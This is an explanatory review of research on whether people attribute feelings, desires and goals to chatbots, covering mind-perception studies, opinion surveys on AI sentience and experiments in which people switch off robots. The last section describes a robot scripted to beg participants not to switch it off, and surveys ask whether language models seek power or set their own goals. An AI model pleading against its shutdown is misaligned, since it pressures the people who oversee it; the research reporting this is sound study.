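# Do People Think Chatbots Have Feelings and Desires, and Does It Change How Dangerous They Think AI Is?

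## What does it mean to attribute a mind to a chatbot, and how is that measured?

Mind attribution is a person's judgment that something has a given mental capacity, such as feeling pain, remembering a face or wanting company. People make such judgments about each other, dogs, gods and, more recently, chatbots, which are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika that converse in ordinary language. A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that developers train on vast amounts of text to continue and answer text. Much of that text consists of people describing what they feel and want, so chatbots produce similar descriptions. Psychologists and pollsters have asked how many people believe those descriptions, and whether those who do find AI more dangerous, trust it more, or want stricter laws for it.

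The biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and published two essays about it in May 2026. He asked what it is like to be Claude. In the reply, which the writer James Gleick reproduces in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, Claude first said it couldn't be certain about having an inner life, then described the exchange as "genuinely engaging, the kind of conversation I seem to thrive in". Dawkins later gave Claude the text of a novel he was writing and was so impressed by the response that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!"

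It is easy to confuse three questions here, as it would be if a chatbot had written "I am sad" or "I want you to stay". The first is whether Claude felt anything, which philosophers and scientists disagree about. The second is whether Dawkins believed that it did, which he answered. The third is what his belief changes, such as how far he would rely on Claude's advice or how he would feel about someone deleting it. Researchers can study what people believe, and the effects of those beliefs, without settling whether the beliefs are true.

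Dawkins volunteered his opinion, but most people have to be asked for theirs. "Does it have a mind?" is a poor question because people do not treat having a mind as a single property.

### Two dimensions, or three

Before 2007, researchers generally assumed that people place things on a single scale from less mind to more. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested this assumption with an online survey about 13 characters, including a baby, a grown man and woman, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one of 18 mental capacities. Visitors who picked pain, for example, compared all 78 possible pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which of the two was more capable of feeling it. The researchers collected 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people.

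Factor analysis, which works on correlations, turned these ratings into "dimensions". Every character has an average score for hunger, another for fear, and so on. If the characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear, one underlying scale could stand in for both. Factor analysis is used to find a few underlying scales from which one could rebuild nearly all the correlations. Each capacity has a loading on each scale, which here can be read as the correlation between the two. Researchers usually then rotate the scales so that each capacity loads heavily on as few of them as possible. Last, they name each scale, using their own judgment about what the capacities that load heavily on it have in common.

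Two scales accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the ratings. Gray and colleagues called one experience, the perceived capacity to feel, and hunger, fear and pain loaded most heavily on it. They called the other agency, the perceived capacity to think, plan and act, and self-control, morality and memory loaded most heavily on it. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

The old single scale was still a fair approximation. Gray and colleagues report that experience explained 88 percent of the variance and agency only 8 percent, but those figures describe the dimensions before rotation, when the first is close to a general "how much mind" scale. Summing the squared loadings in their supplement shows that each dimension explains a little under half of the variance after rotation.

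The second dimension helps distinguish between kinds of moral judgment. The researchers also asked people which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, and which they would find more painful to harm. Deserving punishment correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. The exact values deserve little weight because there were just 13 characters, only one of them a machine, but the difference is large. If it carries over to chatbots, people who worry about what chatbots might do could be attributing quite different capacities to them than people who worry about how chatbots are treated.

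Some of the capacities that matter most for chatbots load strongly on both dimensions. Consciousness, explained in the survey as having experiences and being aware of things, loaded 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. Desire, explained as longing or hoping for things, loaded 0.76 on experience and 0.64 on agency. So when someone says that a chatbot "wants" something, it is unclear whether they are attributing experience or agency to it.

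Ten years later, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argued in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that Gray's team had answered a different question than people had assumed. Participants who compared 78 pairs of characters on pain alone had to think about how the characters differed, but not about whether pain goes together with joy or memory. Weisman and colleagues instead had each participant rate a character, at first a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). They then analysed which capacities people tended to attribute together.

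The same three clusters appeared in each of four studies, the last of which covered 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human. The researchers named the clusters body (hunger, pain, tiredness, fear), heart (embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong) and mind (remembering, recognising someone, seeing, working toward a goal). Each cluster mixes experience (feeling) with agency (doing). Participants were willing to say that a robot senses temperatures, a kind of experience, but unwilling to say that it can tell right from wrong, which Gray's team had counted as agency.

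The two-way and three-way splits are probably both correct, for different purposes. When Weisman and colleagues repeated the older task of comparing characters with their own 40 capacities, they again found experience and agency. The two-way split seems to describe how people sort beings, and the three-way split how they sort the contents of a mind. The choice of beings may also shape the clusters. In the studies with only beetles and robots, "doing computations" loaded between −0.73 and −0.79 on the body factor, which seems to largely reflect the difference between a beetle and a robot. With 21 entities, the loading weakened to −0.40.

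In the three-way result, "having desires" and "being conscious" fell under body, together with hunger, while "working toward a goal" fell under mind. A person might therefore agree that a chatbot pursues goals but deny that it desires anything, without seeing a contradiction. But neither team asked about a chatbot. Weisman and colleagues collected their data in the winter of 2015 to 2016, years before ChatGPT, and their survey showed the robot as a photograph with a two-word label.

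### Why people do it

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental traits to nonhuman things. People do it unevenly; someone may plead with his car but ignore his thermostat, for example. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) explain this unevenness with three factors. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. A pair of eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger it, according to Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, which reports on Epley's work. The second is the need to make sense of what a thing is doing, or effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, or sociality motivation. People who lack connection to other humans should be more inclined to find humanlike qualities elsewhere.

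A chatbot scores high on all of these. Although it has no eyes, it writes in the first person, its answers are hard to predict, and it is available at any hour. The theory also implies that impressions of the same chatbot should differ between users, and from day to day for the same user.

In their best-known experiment, from the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford had a desktop computer tutor students, test them and then praise its own performance as a tutor. Some students then rated the tutoring on that same computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Students who used the same computer rated the tutoring more favorably. They were experienced computer users, and they denied having been polite to a computer. Nass and his colleagues concluded that people automatically apply the social rules they use with each other to computers, without believing that the computer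 is a person.

The original experiment had ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found no difference between the conditions. The average rating was 5.7 in both, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 in the original. Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty, since a computer that commented on one's work was remarkable in the early 1990s but ordinary by 2022. If so, social responses to chatbots may fade too. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite in both conditions. The ratings fit this explanation rather well, because both groups gave about the rating that only the polite group gave in 1994. Whichever explanation is right, the experiment is weak evidence about chatbots, because its computer avoided the word "I" and emotional language, and chatbots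 often use both.

Treating a chatbot politely is different from believing it has a mind. People may type "please" and "thank you" out of good manners, so counting those words doesn't measure whether they hold that belief.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gives another reason to be careful. He describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the electricity through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one works through the program, assuming that it runs as its makers intended. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then works out which move would be rational. This method works whether one speaks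 of the computer's "beliefs" or its "information store". Dennett's definition leaves open whether the computer really has beliefs, and he holds that one can take the intentional stance without any view about whether the machine is conscious.

So a user who says a chatbot "wants to please me" may mean it literally, as Dawkins seems to have done. She may be following social habit, as Nass's students did with their tutor. Or she may mean only that the assumption helps her predict the chatbot's answers. If a questionnaire asks her whether "this chatbot wants things," she will tick the same box in all three cases.

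### What "anthropomorphism" refers to

Researchers use the word "anthropomorphism" for a tendency in a person, a feature of a product, and a belief. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that studies of robots constantly mix these up, which makes it hard to know whether an effect came from a robot's design or from people's inferences about the robot. They sort the existing questionnaires using these distinctions.

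A person's tendency to attribute minds to nonhuman things is fairly stable. It is usually measured with a 30-item questionnaire about how far technology, animals and nature have traits such as emotions, intentions and free will. *Who Sees Human?*, which introduced a measure of this kind, reports that people's scores predict how much moral concern and trust they extend to an agent. A cue is a feature of the product or of the language used about it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list names, voices, faces, emotional language and first-person self-reference among the cues that designers add deliberately. They point out that ordinary grammar can also act as a cue, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already casts the program as a speaker. The belief is what a particular person thinks about a particular chatbot,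 and it is the main concern here. A cue may fail to produce the belief, and a person with a strong tendency may form it with hardly any cue.

Some instruments measure more than one of these things. Phillips and de Visser note that the "anthropomorphism" scale in the Godspeed series, a widely used robot questionnaire, combines items about how a robot looks with items about what people attribute to it. The 30-item tendency measure has a milder version of this problem. Some of its items are about technology, so if its scores predict beliefs about chatbots, that is partly because those items cover something very similar.

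Anti-anthropomorphism is a refusal to describe or think of AI in mental terms, on the ground that it is only a machine. It differs from a low score on any of these measures, since a person can consider the question with an open mind and conclude that a chatbot feels nothing. An anti-anthropomorphist regards the vocabulary as a mistake from the start, and may object to "the chatbot is trying to finish the task" as firmly as to "the chatbot is lonely". Whether this habit is safe is disputed. Dennett, writing about chess, remarked that a player is free to refuse the intentional stance but will keep losing.

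### Sliders, yes-or-no items and lists

Surveys of beliefs about chatbots mostly use one of three formats. One is a slider, on which people rate a chatbot from 1, for no consciousness at all, to 100, for clear consciousness. A slider captures fine differences, but the same answers can be summarized in very different ways. Suppose 100 people answer, and 40 leave the slider at 1, 40 set it to 20 and 20 set it to 70. The average is about 22. A researcher could accurately report that 60 percent of people see some consciousness in the chatbot, or that 20 percent put it above the midpoint. It is also unclear what the people who chose 20 mean. They may think the chatbot is slightly conscious, or that there is a one-in-five chance that it is fully conscious.

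A sentience question with the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure" avoids the cut-off problem and is easy to repeat from year to year. Sentience is the capacity to sense and to have good or bad feelings, but respondents use their own definitions unless the survey provides one. "Not sure" covers both people who have read widely and remain undecided and people who have never thought about it. It also matters a great deal whether the question is about one named chatbot or any existing AI, because a single sentient system would justify a "yes" to the broader question.

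Some studies ask people to rate a list of specific capacities, which avoids abstract terms. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to rate LLMs on 40 capacities, each on a seven-point scale. They drew the list from earlier work, including that of Weisman's team, and excluded anyone who finished it in under 80 seconds, or two seconds per item. A list like this can show that someone attributes memory but not pain to a chatbot, a difference that a single rating would hide. This makes it the best of the three measures for questions about risk, because planning and suffering have such different implications. Its weakness is that people can interpret several items in a purely technical sense. A computer "remembers things" in a sense that nobody disputes,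 so a high rating for memory need not mean that someone attributes a mind to it, and an average across all 40 capacities mixes ratings like that with ratings for feeling tired.

A survey item that asks about the wrong thing can't measure belief in chatbot minds, whatever its answer format. In May 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how far they agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68 percent agreed, a third of them only "somewhat", while 20 percent were neutral and 12 percent disagreed. The 68 percent is not a finding about AI, because a respondent thinking only of her dog should agree with the statement, and a robot is not a chatbot in any case. The item is more like the questionnaires for a general tendency to anthropomorphise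 than a question about a particular machine. The disagreement is, if anything, more informative. Read strictly, the statement is false only if animals, nature and robots all lack feelings, so the 12 percent who disagreed are a minimum for the share of Americans who deny feelings to robots.

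## How many people think chatbots are conscious or have feelings?

Several surveys ask about AI directly, and their results differ widely. *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, published by Live Science in 2024, reported that most people believe chatbots have experiences just as humans do. In surveys from 2023, only about one in five Americans said that any existing AI was sentient, and one in ten said ChatGPT was. The results differ mostly because of people who are nearly sure that a chatbot has no inner life. Researchers who used a slider counted these people as seeing some consciousness in it, but many of the same people would probably say no if asked to choose between yes, no and not sure.

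### Just above the minimum

The Live Science story was about a survey by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, published in April 2024. They recruited 300 people in the United States, gave them a short description of ChatGPT, and had them rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Of the participants, 33 percent chose 1 and 67 percent chose a higher number.

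Colombatto and Fleming accurately concluded that a majority attributed "some possibility" of consciousness to ChatGPT. Later accounts made broader claims. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness", and quoted her as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science added the comparison with humans and, in its headline, described the sample of US residents as ChatGPT users.

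The 67 percent includes both people who chose 2 on this scale and people who chose 100. Since 1 means that ChatGPT clearly has no experiences, a person who chose 2 is almost certain that it has none. Readers need the whole distribution of answers to know how many of the 67 percent are this close to certain.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports an experiment on trust in which 410 Americans answered the same question in July and August 2024. This time 43 percent chose 1, and the other 57 percent saw some possibility of consciousness. The average answer was 21.5, but the median was only 6, so half of the participants answered 6 or lower. The claim that most people think ChatGPT might be conscious is therefore true if any answer above 1 counts, but not if only answers above 6 do.

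Given that average, at most about two in five participants can have thought ChatGPT more likely conscious than not. If 41 percent had chosen 51, just past the midpoint, and everyone else had chosen 1, the average would already have been 21.5. The real share is probably a good deal smaller, because many of the others chose a number higher than 1. The average among all participants who answered above 1 was about 37.

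The same participants gave ChatGPT lower ratings for feelings than for consciousness. Their average rating was 12 out of 100 across ten states such as fear, guilt, happiness and hope, compared with 59 across ten intellectual capacities such as memory, planning and reasoning. People who rated ChatGPT higher on feelings also tended to rate it higher on consciousness, and the same was true, less strongly, for intellect. This fits the finding by Gray's team that consciousness was related to both agency and experience. Some people who call ChatGPT a little conscious may be thinking of its intelligence.

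A Polish survey repeated the slider question on a much larger sample. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74 percent of 1,736 people in a nationwide online panel put ChatGPT above the minimum on the 1–100 scale, with only small differences by age, education and politics. The paper treats this as a close match with the American result, but the match is only in the share of people who chose a number above 1. That share could be the same whether the typical answer was 5 or much higher.

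### Yes, no and not sure

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, conducts the longest-running survey series on AI sentience, known as AIMS. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave, for which the polling firm Ipsos recruited 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, balanced to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The institute surveyed another 1,169 adults in the spring of 2023, added a supplementary survey of 1,099 that summer, and ran a third wave in late 2024.

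AIMS respondents read a definition of sentience as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, and say whether they think any robots or AIs that exist now are sentient. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which covers the 2021 and 2023 surveys, reports that 18.8 percent answered yes, 42.2 percent no and 39.0 percent not sure.

This question is about any AI. When the institute asked about ChatGPT by name in 2023, the share saying yes was about half as large. According to *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, a summary of the results, 10 percent of people said that ChatGPT was sentient, 37 percent were not sure and 53 percent said that it was not. The 10 percent figure is the most relevant one in these surveys for how many people firmly believe that a chatbot has feelings, though it is now more than three years old.

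A headline can easily leave out the large "not sure" group. One could also count that group with the yeses and report that nearly half of Americans think ChatGPT is or may be sentient, but that would be about as misleading as the two-thirds figure from the slider.

In the 2021 wave, the same people answered several versions of one question, and their answers varied with the format. They split between yes, no and not sure when asked whether AI could ever be sentient. Most seemed to think it likely when asked about the next 100 years, and a majority guessed 20 years or fewer when asked how long it would take. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that people expressed more uncertainty on the categorical question and more belief on the numerical ones. Part of the difference arose because the calculation for the last question left out everyone who thought sentient AI was impossible.

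A better comparison of the two formats comes from the second half of 2024, when researchers used both on Americans recruited through the same platform, Prolific. Colombatto's team ran the slider study there that summer. In November and December, the Sentience Institute put its yes-or-no question to 1,510 Prolific users alongside its usual sample. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 11 percent of the Prolific users said sentient AI exists, 25 percent were not sure and 64 percent said no.

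If everyone inclined to answer "yes" or "not sure" would also move a slider off the minimum, they would account for 36 of the 57 percent of people who moved it. The other 21 percent would have to be people who would answer "no", and they would make up about a third of everyone giving that answer. The fraction is rough, because the two samples contained different people and the questions were not identical. Asking about any AI should have produced more yeses than asking about ChatGPT alone, while asking about sentience instead of consciousness may have produced fewer. Still, a substantial number of people seem able to answer "no" to a poll and 5 out of 100 on a slider without having changed their minds.

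The results also depend on the sample. In the census-balanced Ipsos sample from the same months, 17 percent said yes, 45 percent no and 38 percent not sure. Prolific users were more sceptical and knew more about AI (64 percent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the Ipsos sample). Pauketat and colleagues found that demographics and experience explained none of the gap between the samples on a broader measure of mind attribution. If anything, those characteristics predicted that Prolific users would see more mind in AI. Academics recruit heavily from Prolific, so their studies may somewhat understate how many Americans believe that AIs have minds.

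### What the public and AI researchers expect

A third approach is to ask for a probability. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They told respondents that a system with subjective experience has its own point of view, from which it perceives and feels things. Some respondents then gave the probability that such an AI system already existed, and that one would exist by certain later dates.

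The public's median answer for the present was 5 percent, and the average was 16 percent. These are close to the slider results from the same summer, which had a median of 6 and an average of 21.5. The similarity suggests that many people treat the slider as a probability scale, which would make sense because its end points describe how clear the matter is rather than how much consciousness there is.

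The AI researchers' median was 1 percent and their average 12 percent. About half of them therefore gave a probability of at least 1 percent, which counts as seeing "some possibility" that an AI is conscious under the rule that produced the two-thirds headline. On these figures, the typical researcher and the typical member of the public both think it very unlikely, but a minority in each group, large enough to pull up the average, disagrees. Live Science instead contrasted a credulous public with experts who overwhelmingly reject the idea.

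Both groups think AI is more likely to have subjective experience in the future. The public's median estimate rises to 30 percent for 2034 and 60 percent for 2100, and the researchers' rises to 25 and 70 percent. Other respondents named the year by which the probability would reach a given level, and the median year for a 50 percent chance was 2050 in both groups. Those respondents could not answer "never", so their dates are probably too early. When asked separately, the median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 10 percent.

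The public and researchers also differ on which tasks they think an AI would need subjective experience for. Most of the public thought that an AI could not perform at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books without it. There was no capability on the list that most researchers thought required it. This difference could matter for future surveys, because someone who thinks that good therapy requires feelings, and then gets good therapy from a chatbot, has to revise one of her beliefs and may decide that the chatbot has feelings.

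Dreksler and colleagues also asked what should be done about AI systems with subjective experience. The public was consistently more cautious:

| Statement about AI with subjective experience | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should implement safeguards now | 85% agree | 68% agree |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% agree | 41% agree, 40% disagree |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
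| Governments should ban it | 31% agree, 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
| It is more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59% agree, 14% disagree | 46% agree, 25% disagree |

The 85 percent support for safeguards is less informative than it looks, because few people would oppose safeguards in general and the statement didn't specify the risks or whether they threatened people or the AI. Only 31 percent of the public in Dreksler's survey supported a government ban, which is surprising given that 66 percent of the representative 2024 AIMS sample supported banning the development of sentient AI. Part of the gap arises because the AIMS percentages exclude people with no opinion and its scale has no neutral point. Excluding people who neither agreed nor disagreed from Dreksler's figures raises public support for a ban to 43 percent. Differences in the wording or the samples must explain the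 rest of the gap.

Strong majorities of both the American public and researchers said that an AI with subjective experience should have responsibilities, such as answering for its actions and being honest. Far fewer supported giving it freedom of expression or a vote. Before giving an AI some moral consideration, the median member of the public wanted to be 67 percent confident that it had subjective experience, and the median researcher 65 percent. The median public estimate for current systems was 5 percent, far below the public's own threshold.

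### Next to a rock, an ant and a company

A rating of 12 or 21 out of 100 is easier to interpret alongside ratings of other entities. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Each participant saw 13, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. For experience, participants rated how far the entity could feel physical or emotional pain and pleasure, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). For agency, they rated how far it could make plans and work towards goals, and how far it could exercise self-control.

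Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience as statistically indistinguishable from that of a rock or a hard drive. They rated Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, slightly higher. The highest-rated AI was a robot puppy called Jennie, at 17, compared with 97 for an adult human. Participants rated an ant far higher than Jennie, and a corporation slightly higher, presumably because a corporation has people in it.

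Chatbots scored higher on agency. The AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie to 39 for Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, compared with 4 for a rock and 94 for an adult human. The scores for ChatGPT, Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa did not differ significantly from each other. All three scored above the rock and the hard drive, below the ant, and far below the chimpanzee and the corporation. The ant also scored above the chicken. Its score is partly due to the descriptions, which mentioned that ants work together to build nests.

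People's moral judgments about ChatGPT did not simply follow from these ratings. Participants rated ChatGPT level with a cat on how wrong it would be for it to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. They also thought harming ChatGPT was somewhat worse than harming a rock, though they rated the two as equally incapable of feeling pain. So some moral concern for chatbots doesn't seem to depend on believing that they suffer.

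The study also shows a weakness in the slider surveys. A plate received the lowest average experience rating, but that average was 3.6, not 0. Some participants must therefore have rated the plate above the minimum, whether carelessly, as a joke or because they meant it. Neither the American surveys by Colombatto's team nor the Polish one included a plate, so nobody knows how many of the 57, 67 or 74 percent who rated a chatbot above the minimum would have done the same for a plate.

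### Is belief rising?

Belief that sentient AI already exists barely changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the first and second waves of AIMS. *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* reports that 18 percent held this belief in 2021. The share was close to 20 percent in 2023 and 17 percent in late 2024. The margins of error are about 3 points, so these figures are compatible with no change.

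Some related beliefs did change. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compared 93 measures between the first two waves and found significant changes in nine. People attributed more mind to current AI, particularly the ability to think analytically, and thought AI was more likely to become sentient within 100 years. This is a sensible reaction to ChatGPT. It reasoned better than people had expected, and they concluded that it could reason, but not that it could feel.

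If anything, the slider results suggest that Americans became less likely to see ChatGPT as conscious. The share who gave it the minimum score rose from 33 to 43 percent over the 13 months between the two surveys, a larger change than chance would easily produce with samples of this size. In the later survey, about half the participants had first completed a task in which they received advice supposedly from ChatGPT, but they gave slightly higher consciousness ratings than the rest, so the task is unlikely to explain the fall. Still, two surveys are too few to establish a trend, and the mix of people willing to take part in online studies may have changed between them.

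The strongest evidence for a rise comes from a less direct method. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) asked around 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like...", and analysed nearly 12,000 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. Answers ranged from a tool or a library to a friend, a brain, a god and a thief. The study scored how humanlike each metaphor was by hiding the word for AI and using a language model to estimate how likely each pronoun was to fill the gap. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "he" or "she" to the probability of "it". "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is much more natural than "It is a teacher".

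Over this period the human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34 percent and their warmth, meaning how friendly and caring they made AI seem, by 41 percent. The AIMS figure for sentient AI stayed flat over roughly the same time, and the slider ratings fell. These findings are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for how AI works and told people not to worry about accuracy. Someone can call AI a teacher because of what it does for them while being certain that it isn't conscious. The metaphors are probably a better measure of how people use AI, and how familiar it has become, than of whether people believe it has feelings.

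The main weakness of this evidence is its age, since the latest AIMS figures on sentience date from the end of 2024. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025, but the institute's most recent report on the series, from February 2026, only covers data through 2024. Meanwhile, chatbot use has grown to 49 percent of US adults, up from 33 percent two years earlier, according to a Pew Research Center estimate cited in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Many now use them for company. When researchers screened 4,031 people for Imagining the Digital Future's *AI Companion Poll* (2026), 36 percent of those under 30 and 14 percent of those aged 65 and over qualified as users of AI companions.

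The share of respondents who said yes to the AIMS question was 18 percent in 2021 and 17 percent in 2024, but the two groups may have had rather different machines in mind. The question is about "robots/AIs", and ChatGPT did not exist in 2021. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that when Americans were asked in February 2026 what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29 percent named chatbots and only 8 percent named robots or science fiction.

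There is much less evidence from outside the United States and Europe. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs an international series of surveys and discussions, had heard from more than 6,000 people in 70 countries by the time it published *How the World Lives with AI*. CIP's research director, Zarinah Agnew, reports that nearly one in five people find romantic relationships with AI acceptable, and that more than one in ten would consider one themselves if the technology were advanced enough. Participants also described times when an AI seemed to understand them, and some called it "he" or "she". But a person can enjoy being understood by a chatbot, or approve of someone else's romance with one, and still give it a 1 on the slider.

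## Do people think chatbots have goals, desires or a will to survive?

When researchers ask about chatbots' goals, people seem to judge them separately from feelings and intelligence, so someone who thinks a chatbot feels nothing may still think it has goals. There is far less evidence on whether people think chatbots have a survival drive, meaning a wish or tendency to avoid being switched off, deleted or replaced. No published survey seems to have asked ordinary people whether ChatGPT, or any other chatbot, wants to keep running. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people switched off robots, and from polls that ask slightly different questions about shutdown.

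### Goals of its own

In its supplementary AIMS survey of summer 2023, the Sentience Institute asked how far the large language models of the time seek power, have their own motivations and decide their own goals, along with questions about feelings and analytical thinking. A factor analysis put the first three items on a dimension of their own, with loadings of 0.86, 0.85 and 0.74. Squaring the loadings suggests that the dimension accounts for between 55 and 74 percent of the variation in people's answers to each item. The items on feelings and competence fell on other dimensions. So someone who thinks LLMs seek power very likely also thinks they have their own motivations, but we can infer much less about whether that person thinks they feel anything or reason well.

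This separates working toward a goal from choosing one, which earlier studies had kept together. Gray's team counted planning and self-control as agency, and Weisman's team found that "working toward a goal" went with remembering and seeing. A car's navigation system works toward a destination, but nobody thinks it picked the destination. The AIMS items measure perceived autonomy, the capacity to set one's own goals and act without being told to. The agency ratings from Ladak's team did not cover this, so ChatGPT's modest score there doesn't show whether people think it has any goals that nobody gave it.

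Suppose one person thinks a chatbot is quietly trying to gain influence but feels nothing, and another thinks it is hurt by insults but has no plans of its own. On a single scale from less mind to more, both might give it the same middling score. A question about sentience would separate them, but it would group the first person with sceptics who think a chatbot is no different from a calculator. The first person may well be more frightened than the second. Testing whether autonomy causes fear needs an experiment, such as the one in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), which varied the autonomy of a hypothetical assistant.

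The AIMS result calls for some caution. It rests on three items, which is about the fewest researchers will accept as a dimension. Two of the three concern having something of one's "own", and similar wording tends to produce similar answers. All three also describe things most people would not want from an AI, so general suspicion of the technology could raise all three ratings together. Factor analysis shows only which judgments go together. It can't show how common they are, because the loadings would be the same if everyone's ratings were ten points lower.

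### "It's a computer program"

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied how users prefer chatbots to apologise for mistakes such as inventing a citation, but it also provides some evidence on how high such ratings are. Its 162 participants, recruited through Prolific, rated AI chatbots on several seven-point scales and explained their ratings in their own words.

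| Scale | What it covers | Average (1–7) | Most common explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Thinking, remembering, making plans and pursuing goals, self-restraint, telling right from wrong, understanding how others feel, conveying thoughts or feelings | 3.77 | Chatbots work mechanically, by processing information (66%) |
| Anthropomorphism | A mind of its own, intentions, free will, desires, beliefs, consciousness, emotions | 2.39 | Chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness (66%) |
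| Control and responsibility | Control over what it thinks, feels and does, and responsibility for the consequences | 2.53 | Chatbots are only code (39%) |

The agency average is just below the midpoint of 4 and 1.4 points above the anthropomorphism average, a large gap on a seven-point scale. This may be because the agency scale includes remembering and thinking, which many people will attribute to any computer, whereas the anthropomorphism scale covers intentions, free will and desires. That would fit the AIMS result, in which ratings of competence differed from ratings of having goals of one's own. But the anthropomorphism scale also covers consciousness and emotions. Participants who firmly denied that chatbots have feelings would lower the average even if they thought chatbots had intentions, so 2.39 can't be read as a rating of perceived goals.

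Participants also explained their ratings in writing. One who gave chatbots 3.14 for agency wrote "It's a computer program" and added that it makes suggestions based on patterns. This is consistent with the rating, because a person can believe a chatbot is a program and still expect it to remember things and make plans. Other answers are harder to reconcile with the ratings. One participant described chatbots as "powerful tools" that still need human oversight, but gave them 5.43 for anthropomorphism, one of the highest scores that Ashktorab and colleagues quote. Another allowed that a chatbot can have a mind of its own, though not beyond what the user requests, and gave it 1.86.

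People who switch between Dennett's stances without noticing would be expected to give answers like these. Given these answers, a researcher who counted mentions of "tool" or "program" would reach a different conclusion about the same people than one who looked only at their ratings, and neither measure is clearly the right one.

When participants explained who controls a chatbot's behaviour, 31 percent of the answers pointed to the people who build and use it. One participant wrote that AI should not be held responsible for its actions "until it is proven sentient". Gray's respondents, by contrast, linked punishment to agency much more than to experience. The participant's comment is only one answer, but if many people agree with it, they might excuse a chatbot they consider unfeeling even when they think it acted deliberately.

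### Switching off a robot that asks to stay on

A survival drive could belong with either feelings or goals. People might think that a chatbot fears deletion, as an animal fears death, or that it feels no fear but would avoid deletion because it has a goal it hasn't finished. The experiments on switching off robots touch on both ideas, but their designers did not set out to separate them.

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut disconnects the computer HAL, whose speech slows as its memory goes. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) recreated the scene in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a mobile face. Each participant played the code-breaking game Mastermind with the robot as a partner for eight minutes. The robot suggested clever moves to some participants and poor ones to others. It either asked politely to make a suggestion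 or insisted that it was its turn. Participants knew from their instructions that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot began to beg, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial.

All 38 participants in the final analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds when it was clever and polite, 17.7 seconds when it was polite but bad at the game, 15.3 seconds when it was clever but pushy, and 11.8 seconds when it was neither clever nor polite. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people perceive intelligent robots as more alive, reasoning that nobody would mind switching off a robot that did not seem at all alive.

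I is a big step from a delay to a belief.

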